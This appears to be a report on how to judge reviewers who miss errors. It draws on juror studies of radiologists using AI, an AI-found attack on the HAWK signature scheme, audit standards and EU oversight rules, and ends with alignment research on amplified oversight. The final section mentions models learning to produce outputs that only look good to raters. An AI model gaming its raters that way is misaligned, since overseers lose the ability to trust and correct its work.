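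The hindsight experiments did not test this rule, but both reasons for it apply to AI. Developers can change a model or add a filter within days of a failure, and the public is safer if they do. Even if the new filter catches the old flaw every time, that is not evidence that a reviewer should have caught it earlier, because the developer built the filter after learning what to look for.

Investigators still need to study the repair to prevent another accident, so an AI regulator would have to separate that work from decisions about blame. Rule 407 also has exceptions. For example, a lawyer may use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the owner disputes this. Under a similar rule for AI, if a developer claimed that no filter could have stopped a harmful output, a regulator could cite a filter the developer installed the following week as evidence against that claim.

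## When an AI finds what a human expert missed

If an AI system flagged a flaw on the day of the review, its alert is harder to dismiss as evidence than the output of a filter built after the accident. The alert proves that a tool that existed at the time could detect the flaw, and it gave any reviewer who saw it a reason to look again. But it does not prove that a competent person would have seen the flaw without help, though jurors may assume that it does.

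### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), 1,334 US adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that nobody had used AI, and others that an AI had caught the abnormality or had also missed it. Two further groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. Each participant then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

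| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist: brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(Xi and Shroff swap the first two brain-bleed figures. The table follows Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.)

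An AI that caught the abnormality hurt the radiologist's defence, but one that missed it barely helped, and the differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. But if a good AI also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see, which is a reason to judge the radiologist more leniently.

Participants did become more lenient when they learned that the AI had a "false omission rate" of 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it cleared contained an abnormality. A rate that low doesn't necessarily mean the AI is reliable. If 10 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that cleared all 1,000 would have a false omission rate of 1% without detecting any of them. A court would learn more from the AI's detection rate for bleeds like the one in the case.

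The remaining group read that the AI had caught the abnormality but that half of its alarms were false. Xi and Shroff report that disclosing such error rates also made participants less likely to blame the radiologist. Some leniency is reasonable, because a radiologist who overrules such an alarm will often be right. But an even chance of a brain bleed is still a strong reason to look carefully before overruling it.

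Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that Bernstein's group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that an AI had flagged a scan and that the radiologist had missed a bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the alert.

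The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, which does not suggest greater skill. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort, but the study did not explore their reasons. An early reading is also useful in practice because it records what the radiologist saw before the AI could influence them. But a hospital could have radiologists spend ten seconds on it as a formality, only to impress juries.

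Doctors can protect themselves more simply by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries about this because patients then go through unnecessary scans and tests that everyone pays for.

### Advice that turned out badly

An AI's advice can also protect a doctor who follows it, even when it is wrong. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which US adults judged a hypothetical doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version of the case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

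Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

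| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale. The value 6.07 fits its other statistics.)

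US adults in 2023 rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor chose. In 2020 the difference had been 1.22 points. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the pattern did recur, but the effect was only about a third as large. The wording of the question changed slightly between the studies, so attitudes may not have shifted that much. Even so, the figures don't fit Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the benefit of following AI would grow as AI use became more common.

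The German physicians were more forgiving than either group of laypeople. They also rated the larger dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. If court experts think the same way, an AI's advice could excuse a departure from normal practice. But the evidence is limited, because the physicians were 248 volunteers from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts.

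This experiment is about choosing a treatment, so it is relevant to reviewers who accept or overrule an AI's advice rather than to those who miss something.

None of these studies can show which verdicts were right. The brain bleed in Bernstein's study was fictional, so there is no true detection rate to compare with the jurors' answers. Participants read a short description and answered without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. All the patients came to harm, so the studies also can't show whether following AI lowers a doctor's overall risk of a lawsuit, since good advice may protect a doctor mainly by preventing the injury. People who judged medical AI in 2023 had much weaker systems in mind than a juror would today.

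### A duty to use new tools

The doctors in these AI scenarios already had the system. A reviewer without one may be accused of failing to get it, and that argument usually starts with The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios. Judge Learned Hand pointed out that a suitable receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and already on sale. He reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts, not the trade, ultimately decide what care requires.

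Doctors traditionally had more protection. Tobia and colleagues describe the older test as requiring the skill and knowledge that doctors normally possess, so a doctor who did what other doctors did was usually safe. Some US jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which makes it easier for a court to criticise normal practice.

The Washington Supreme Court had gone further in Helling v. Carey (1974). Eye doctors had not tested a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, because the disease is rare at that age and the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court held them liable anyway, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

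An AI system that is cheap and available to buy can still do harm, for example if half its alarms are false and doctors follow them up. A court applying Hand's reasoning would therefore need to know how the AI performed on cases like the one in dispute, not just that it caught this abnormality.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. At first, a doctor and a machine may do better together because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, though, legal and ethical pressure will push doctors to leave the diagnosis to it. The paper's worry is that doctors could then lose the ability to check the machine's work, and that later systems would learn from records full of earlier systems' diagnoses. They propose changing the liability rules to keep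 doctors meaningfully involved.

The experiments give this argument some support, since participants judged the radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI most harshly. But the pressure to defer is not yet overwhelming. A hospital can reduce the penalty for disagreeing by having radiologists read scans before they see the alert, and its lawyers can tell jurors the AI's error rates. In the cancer study, participants also thought it about as reasonable to reject the AI's unusual advice as to accept it.

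Whether deference is bad depends on how many of the machine's errors doctors still catch. Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements with doctors. A doctor who always overrules it does far more harm than one who always defers. But a doctor who catches only 30 of the machine's 100 errors still improves on the machine alone, provided they don't overrule it too often when it is right.

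### How an AI found the weakness in HAWK

AI alerts are familiar in radiology, but the experts who examined HAWK had little reason to expect that an AI would outdo them. HAWK, published in 2022, is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US standards agency, NIST, considered HAWK as a possible standard, and outside cryptographers tried to break it. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes still under consideration.

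Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the weakness in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the attack became public, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

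HAWK's security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a disguised form, and the secret key undoes the disguise. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in their paper *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could recover the secret key much faster, which would halve HAWK's security in bits. They did not have such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

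Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the details in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*:

1. The attack starts from a symmetry of the number system in which HAWK does its arithmetic. The earlier attacks of this kind that Straznickas and Weis knew of had used a different one, called complex conjugation.
2. Using only the public key, the attacker builds a smaller grid in which the hidden symmetry appears as one of the shortest distances between points.
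3. A method published by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, finds that short distance.
4. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the result into a working secret key.

For HAWK-512, one of the full-strength versions, the estimated number of basic operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. Even 2¹⁰⁸ operations are too many for anyone to perform, but restoring the lost security would require keys about twice as large, and efficiency was HAWK's main selling point. Straznickas and Weis recovered secret keys in a few hours on a single server for HAWK-256, a weaker version the designers had published as a challenge.

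### Whether its reviewers should have caught it

Several experts have made the attack sound easy to find. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, points out that the attack needed only a more thorough use of known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that in hindsight only one modest step was missing.

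The step looks even smaller mathematically. HAWK's number system has just three symmetries that cancel themselves out when applied twice. Earlier attacks had used one, and Straznickas and Weis report that either of the others would have worked. Checking two more symmetries seems quick only to someone who already knows what to check and how to build the smaller grid.

All these remarks came after the attack, so hindsight bias may have shaped them. The experts' earlier statements suggest that the step was hard. Van Gent and Pulles had the best head start but did not find it in the following year. In its May 2026 report, which Straznickas and Weis quote, NIST noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. Ducas says three or four attacks by other researchers had come very close, so capable people were trying. He also says a human reached similar results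 later that week, but the attack was already public by then, and just knowing that an attack exists is a useful hint.

A verdict on the reviewers depends on the date and the tools.

| Reference date | Tools | Was missing the attack a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Published research and ordinary mathematical software | No |
| 14 May 2026 | The same | No |
| 14 May 2026 | The same, plus commercial AI models | Probably not |
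| June 2026 | Mythos Preview and $100,000 | Possibly, for anyone who had both |
| August 2026 | Published research and ordinary mathematical software | Yes, for a new scheme with the same weakness |

In early 2025, nobody had published a way to recover HAWK's secret key from a hidden symmetry, so a reviewer would have had to invent most of the attack. By May 2026 such a method had been published, so the detection rate was presumably higher, but a year of failed attempts by specialists suggests it was still well below one half.

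A reviewer can be blameless for missing a flaw and still be at fault for sounding too confident. NIST avoided sounding too confident about HAWK. Its report encouraged more work on the mathematical problem behind the scheme, and Mattsson (2026), in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, quotes the report as calling a more complete understanding "a primary challenge" for HAWK.

It is harder to say what the commercial AI models of May 2026 would have found. The nearest evidence comes from a month later. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) proposed a much more damaging attack that relied on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. On a toy version of the problem, a key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. At twice the size, it failed in all 51. Nelson and colleagues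 soon acknowledged that one assumption was not good enough.

Ordinary AI tools could therefore expose a mistake in a proposed attack within days. Someone who had relied on that attack without testing it would have had a weak excuse, though Nelson and colleagues had disclosed that they had not yet tested their assumptions. Finding a new attack is harder than checking one. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic assessments, reports that another researcher used GPT-5.6 to produce a separate, weaker attack on HAWK, described in a draft dated 17 July. This makes it more plausible that a reviewer with a commercial model could have found an attack by midsummer, but it is weak evidence about what they could have found in May.

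Mythos Preview was unreleased, so most reviewers could not have used it. Hand faulted tug owners for not carrying radios they could have bought, so his reasoning would not fault these reviewers. If the model were available to them, its price would matter. An academic who studies HAWK in spare time can't spend $100,000 on one check, but a standards agency choosing a signature scheme for the whole internet probably should.

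Even for a reviewer who has Mythos and can afford to run it, one success is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A model that finds the attack in only one of five attempts has a 20% chance of finding it on the first. Anthropic also chose which results to publish. During the successful attempt, one AI agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and the attack emerged only because a second agent kept working on the idea.

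After 28 July, almost anyone who reads the paper would catch the weakness. A reviewer who in August approved a new scheme with the same weakness would have little excuse. In the weeks before publication, HAWK's designers knew about the attack and outside reviewers did not, so a fair rule would have to specify what each reviewer knew, even for reviews done on the same date.

HAWK is an unusually clear case because anyone can run the attack on the challenge version and see that the recovered key works. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, but that attack would take far too much computation to run. Mythos developed it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Before blaming earlier experts for missing an attack like that, an investigator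 would have to do the same checking to establish that the attack was correct.

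## The competent reviewer in audit standards and human oversight rules

Unlike the cryptographers with HAWK, company auditors can rarely run a test to settle an argument about a missed error. Their rules rely heavily on written records instead. US rules are fairly precise about whether an outsider must be able to follow an audit, but much vaguer about which errors the auditor should have found.

### Following the work and finding the error

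After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit records, *AS 1215* (amended version effective 15 December 2026), requires auditors to keep enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. If an auditor tested every 40th invoice, the file should identify the first one so that someone else could select the same invoices.

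The board took this idea from government auditing, where auditors had long reviewed work they had no part in. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* describes a dispute over how capable the imagined auditor should be. Some commenters on the 2003 draft said that only an engagement partner, the senior auditor in charge, could understand everything in the file. The board settled on someone with "a reasonable understanding of audit activities" who has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues.

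Audit records must be clearer when the imagined reader is less skilled. A firm that could write for a veteran partner could leave much more unexplained. In patent law, by contrast, a more skilled imaginary person makes the test harder to pass.

This is a test of whether others can understand a review from its record, so an audit can pass it without finding anything. Suppose the footbridge engineer lists every check, with dates and cell references, but none of the checks compares the units. Any experienced engineer could understand the review from that list, but the units mistake would still be in the spreadsheet. A colleague who found the mistake in ten minutes but wrote nothing down would pass a detection test and fail this one.

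Reviewability is much easier to judge than detection. An inspector can give the file to an experienced auditor and ask whether it makes sense, even if nobody knows whether the accounts contain an error. The rules also make it hard to improve the file afterwards. A firm has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the file. After that, it can add records, with a date and a reason, but it can't delete any. A spoken explanation is not enough to prove that the auditor did work the records don't show.

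Better AI does little to weaken this test, because the imagined reader can remain an ordinary auditor however good the tools become. But the test may exclude good work. An AI might flag a subsidiary as fraudulent because of a pattern across nine million payments that no auditor can follow. Before the audit team can rely on that alert, somebody has to turn it into evidence an auditor can check, such as payments to a supplier that doesn't exist.

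The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to exercise "due professional care", which it defines as reasonable care and diligence, professional skepticism, integrity, and compliance with the relevant rules. Auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that they detect material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is "a high level of assurance" but not a guarantee, and the standard sets no numerical threshold for it.

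Auditing textbooks supply a formula, though auditors often fill it in with words such as "high" and "low":

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Detection risk is the chance that the audit misses an existing misstatement, so it equals 1 − D in the notation for missed errors. Suppose an audit firm accepts a 5% chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong. If the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement is 50%, the audit can miss it at most 10% of the time, so D must be at least 90%. For a simpler company where that chance is 10%, a D of 50% is enough.

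This is a sensible way to plan an audit because it puts more work where errors are more likely. It is less helpful for assigning blame, because an auditor who reasonably planned for a D of 50% will miss half of the misstatements that occur. A missed misstatement alone therefore doesn't show that the plan was careless.

The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) summarises an older rule as requiring "the degree of skill commonly possessed" by other auditors. AS 1000, which replaced that rule, omits the phrase and defines competence as the knowledge, skill and ability to do the assigned work in line with the applicable requirements. The practical effect may be small, since the board said it was reaffirming the existing principles. But a standard based on the skill that auditors commonly have should rise as they adopt better tools, and it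 is less clear that the new standard would.

The older rule, PCAOB's *AS 1015*, also set a reference date, the end of the auditor's fieldwork. Auditors judged accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, using information they could reasonably expect to have before then. An estimate did not become unreasonable because a healthy-looking customer went bankrupt three months later.

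### AI tools in company audits

In March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issued guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with some independence. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), this was the first guidance of its kind from an audit regulator.

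The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) compares procedures and doesn't require an AI tool to match a competent auditor. A firm may tolerate more mistakes from the tool if the expected audit risk is still lower than it would be with the alternatives.

This could favour a tool that reads less carefully than a person. In an invented example, a company has 3,000 contracts, and 50 of them contain an accounting error. An auditor who reads a random sample of 60 will on average see one of the 50, and will almost certainly spot the error. An AI that reads all 3,000 and recognises 70% of the errors will flag 35. The auditor is more likely to catch an error in any contract they read, but the AI finds far more errors across the whole set.

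The comparison is not quite fair to sampling, because auditors use samples to estimate how common errors are as well as to find them. The 15 errors that the AI misses may also have something in common, such as an unusual clause worth a lot of money. The FRC recognises that an AI procedure may cover every item but give weaker evidence about each one, and that there may be no way to compare this numerically with a traditional test. Firms then have to use professional judgement.

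In one of the guidance's two worked examples, an imaginary firm uses AI to summarise board minutes, and an auditor reads the minutes too. The firm considered letting auditors skip the minutes but doubted that current models were consistent enough.

In the other example, AI scores contracts for risk and auditors test only those that score above a threshold. Nobody checks each score. The firm decides how good the tool must be by comparing it with other ways of choosing risky contracts, and relies on tests run before the tool went into use.

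The FRC says that "the human auditor is always accountable". In the contract example, auditors could be at fault for using the tool on unsuitable contracts, or for ignoring signs that it had ranked them badly. The firm could be at fault for approving the tool after weak tests. People made and recorded these decisions, so a court can judge them without imagining someone who reads 3,000 contracts. The FRC's statement can't sensibly mean that auditors are also at fault for every error in a contract they didn't read because they followed the firm's procedure.

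When people review the output, the FRC wants them to be competent to identify its defects, which may require specialists. They should also watch for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have overruled it. The FRC acknowledges in its guidance that reviewers may not reliably notice a tool's mistakes, and gives this as a reason for a firm to restrict how staff use it.

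### Auditing AI developers

Auditors who examine AI developers have far fewer established rules to work with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, using information the companies don't publish. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the proposal. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

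| Level | Time | Rough cost | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; favourable test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
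| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-4 infeasible. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year.

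The last column is the most useful for judging a missed error. If an AAL-1 audit misses a secret training run, we learn almost nothing about how careful the auditors were, because auditors at that level take most of the company's statements on trust. But if they miss an obvious contradiction between two documents, they have failed at something the level is supposed to cover. The levels don't come with detection rates, so we can't use them to judge the cases in between.

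Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. This is more demanding than AS 1215, which only requires that the other auditor be able to understand the work. To repeat an AI audit, the second auditor would need the same access as the first, including to model versions that the company may have stopped using.

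Two of their other recommendations would help with hindsight and dates. Auditors should write down their questions and criteria for success before they see any results. They should also name the model version and safety settings that an audit's conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when these change materially.

Outsiders may still see only part of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports, while company boards and sometimes regulators receive the full version. A redacted report can leave outside experts unable to follow the auditors' reasoning or repeat their work.

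The public can't read an accounting firm's working papers either, so secrecy alone doesn't make this worse than an ordinary company audit. The important difference is that PCAOB inspectors can read them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body could give the unredacted evidence to a second auditor in confidence and publish whether that auditor reached the same conclusion.

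### Audits that comply but fall short

Auditors need some agreement about what they are supposed to do before anyone can say what a competent AI auditor would have caught. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) found little such agreement. It screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system fits into its surroundings. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

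The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, including accuracy and trust. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and its meaning varied among those that did. Some were presented as audits of a whole system but measured only the model inside it.

The 5% figure doesn't describe AI auditing as a whole. Davis and colleagues searched academic databases in November 2024, left out documents from two major standards bodies, and looked at one type of audit. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. Still, an expert witness testifying about normal practice in this area would have had very little to cite.

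A published standard doesn't guarantee a good audit. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of STRmix, a program that helps US crime laboratories decide whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Laboratories must test the program themselves before using it on real cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, specifies what the tests should cover, and at least one court has counted compliance with it in favour of admitting the evidence.

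Jin and colleagues concluded that all five audits could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims. One aim is to establish which samples the program can't handle reliably, and none of the audits did this. The standard allows this partly because its requirements use words like "address" and "consider", so a laboratory can meet them with little or no testing.

The clearest failure concerns a human reviewer. Before running the DNA analysis program STRmix, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample. In one New York audit, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the program missed some people whose DNA was present. The laboratory answered that a "trained analyst" would notice that the program's intermediate results looked odd, correct the input and run it again, but it never tested whether analysts do this. Two other laboratories gave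 the program the true number of people, which nobody knows in a real case.

The laboratory used New York's trained analyst as a safety measure, even though that analyst is a hypothetical reviewer. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by accepting a known fault because a competent user would notice it, without measuring how often users actually notice it.

The study has limits. Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, to find the weakest audit it would allow. The five audit reports came from four laboratories and may not be typical, since about 90 US laboratories use STRmix. Only one report claims compliance with the standard, and three of the audits were finished before the standard existed. Two members of the team often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. None of this weakens the point about the analyst, which anyone can check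 in the laboratory's report.

### What EU law expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act also relies on a competent person. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, lists what those people must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
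- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. Bauer reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

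The Act describes the abilities an overseer should have but doesn't say how many of the system's errors they should catch. A regulator can easily check that a company appointed an overseer and sent them on a course, but checking whether that person can recognise a wrong answer is much harder. Bauer calls procedures like appointment and training a poor proxy for that ability.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 60% of false matches and they work independently, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But both may trust the same convincing AI output, and then the second person adds much less.

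A person can have the authority to override a system without being able to tell when to do so. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who can't tell good decisions from bad ones picks 100 to redo. On average, 95 of those were already right. If the overseer gets fewer than 95 right, the overrides make the results worse.

An override generally helps only if the overseer is more likely than the AI to be right about that case. As AI improves, fewer cases meet this condition, and the overseer has to find them among a growing number that don't. Jurors may make this harder, since in the radiology experiments they were harsher on a doctor who had disagreed with a correct AI.

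An overseer who can't judge the answer may still be able to judge whether anyone should be using the system. Jin and colleagues describe two federal DNA cases in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. The judges didn't need to recalculate anything. A loan officer could similarly reject an AI's decision because the applicant's file was incomplete, or because the bank had never tested the system on self-employed people.

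This kind of oversight is worth requiring, and ordinary experts can testify about whether someone did it properly. It doesn't help catch a wrong answer to a normal case, because that answer will look like the right ones.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Under Article 14, overseers should stay alert to automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

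This figure shows that clinicians accepted wrong suggestions too often to be a reliable safeguard against the AI's mistakes. It doesn't show that AI misled them on almost half of the scans, or that they would have done better without it. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors alone and 44 with AI, and that 20 of the 44 come from trusting a wrong suggestion. Automation bias then explains about 45% of the remaining errors, even though using AI has cut total errors by more than half.

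People may also get worse at working without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

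Any standard based on ordinary reviewers would fall if those reviewers lost skill. If ten years of relying on AI cut the share of engineers who would find the footbridge mistake from 62% to 45%, missing it would become excusable at a T of 50%. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the required detection rate in advance and testing whether reviewers still reach it.

The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to audit firms but excludes it from its guidance, which covers only the quality of individual audits. The omission is awkward because the guidance relies on experienced auditors to test the tools and review their output. If junior auditors no longer read contracts, it isn't obvious how they will gain that experience.

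### A formal model of paying for oversight

In Bauer's model, published in September 2026, clients can't see an overseer's ability in the finished work, and that ability fades when the AI is good because the overseer seldom has to step in. A firm that keeps skilled people on hand may therefore lose business to a cheaper one that only claims to.

The honest firm can set itself apart by promising to pay a large sum, L, if the work fails. Clients can't always prove a failure, so the sum has to make up for the times when they get nothing:

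L ≥ v ÷ θ

Here v is the value of the job and θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure. If the job is worth €100,000 and clients can prove half of all failures, the promise must be at least €200,000. Bauer lowers θ when the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, since the two may miss the same errors. If this cuts θ to 40%, the minimum promise rises to €250,000.

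L can't be more than the firm is able to pay or a court is willing to enforce. English courts will enforce a sum larger than the client's actual loss if it isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping human overseers capable could be such an interest, but that courts will recognize it only if clients already pay for it.

The law is therefore partly self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, no firm can make a large enough promise, no market for proven oversight develops, and courts see no interest to protect. If people expect generous enough awards, the market can develop and give courts a reason to grant them. With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is an enforceable sum of 1.77 times the actual loss. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, expectations can fall below that point and stay there even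 after coverage resumes.

Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify the core of the mathematics, but the legal assumptions are much less certain. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and chose the model's figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from market data. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. The model shows when a firm could afford to prove that its overseers are capable, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

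With a promise to pay, unlike with the hypothetical reviewer, a court needn't decide what a competent person would have noticed, but someone still has to prove that the work failed. If experts could confirm only one failure in 20, the firm would have to promise 20 times the value of the job, but Bauer puts the multiple that English courts have allowed in the past at about four.

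## The ideal overseer in AI alignment research

AI developers need to recognise bad work during training. They often train a model by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. If people can't tell a good output from a bad one that looks good, the model learns to produce outputs that look good.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore imagined a reviewer of their own. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They want a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as it would be if that person:

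- understood all the reasons that the AI produced the output
- had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision

This is the goal of amplified oversight. The older name is scalable oversight, but Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, says in Filan's podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that people had used that term for many different things.

No real person meets either condition. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The move may be excellent for reasons no human player would see.

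This ideal overseer is not all-knowing. In another of their examples, an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. An overseer who understood all the AI's reasons might have approved the same decision. The ideal is mainly for outputs that the AI has reason to think are bad, such as a confident answer it knows is wrong. A hypothetical reviewer in an audit or a hospital also has to catch honest mistakes.

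### A person who consults copies of themselves

Part of the idea goes back to 2016, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to precisely define a person's "enlightened judgment". He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on endlessly. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

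Suppose Hugh has to decide whether a 4,000-page contract does what his client wants. He divides it among ten copies of himself, each of whom divides their part among ten more. After three rounds, nobody has more than four pages to read. Hugh then combines the answers.

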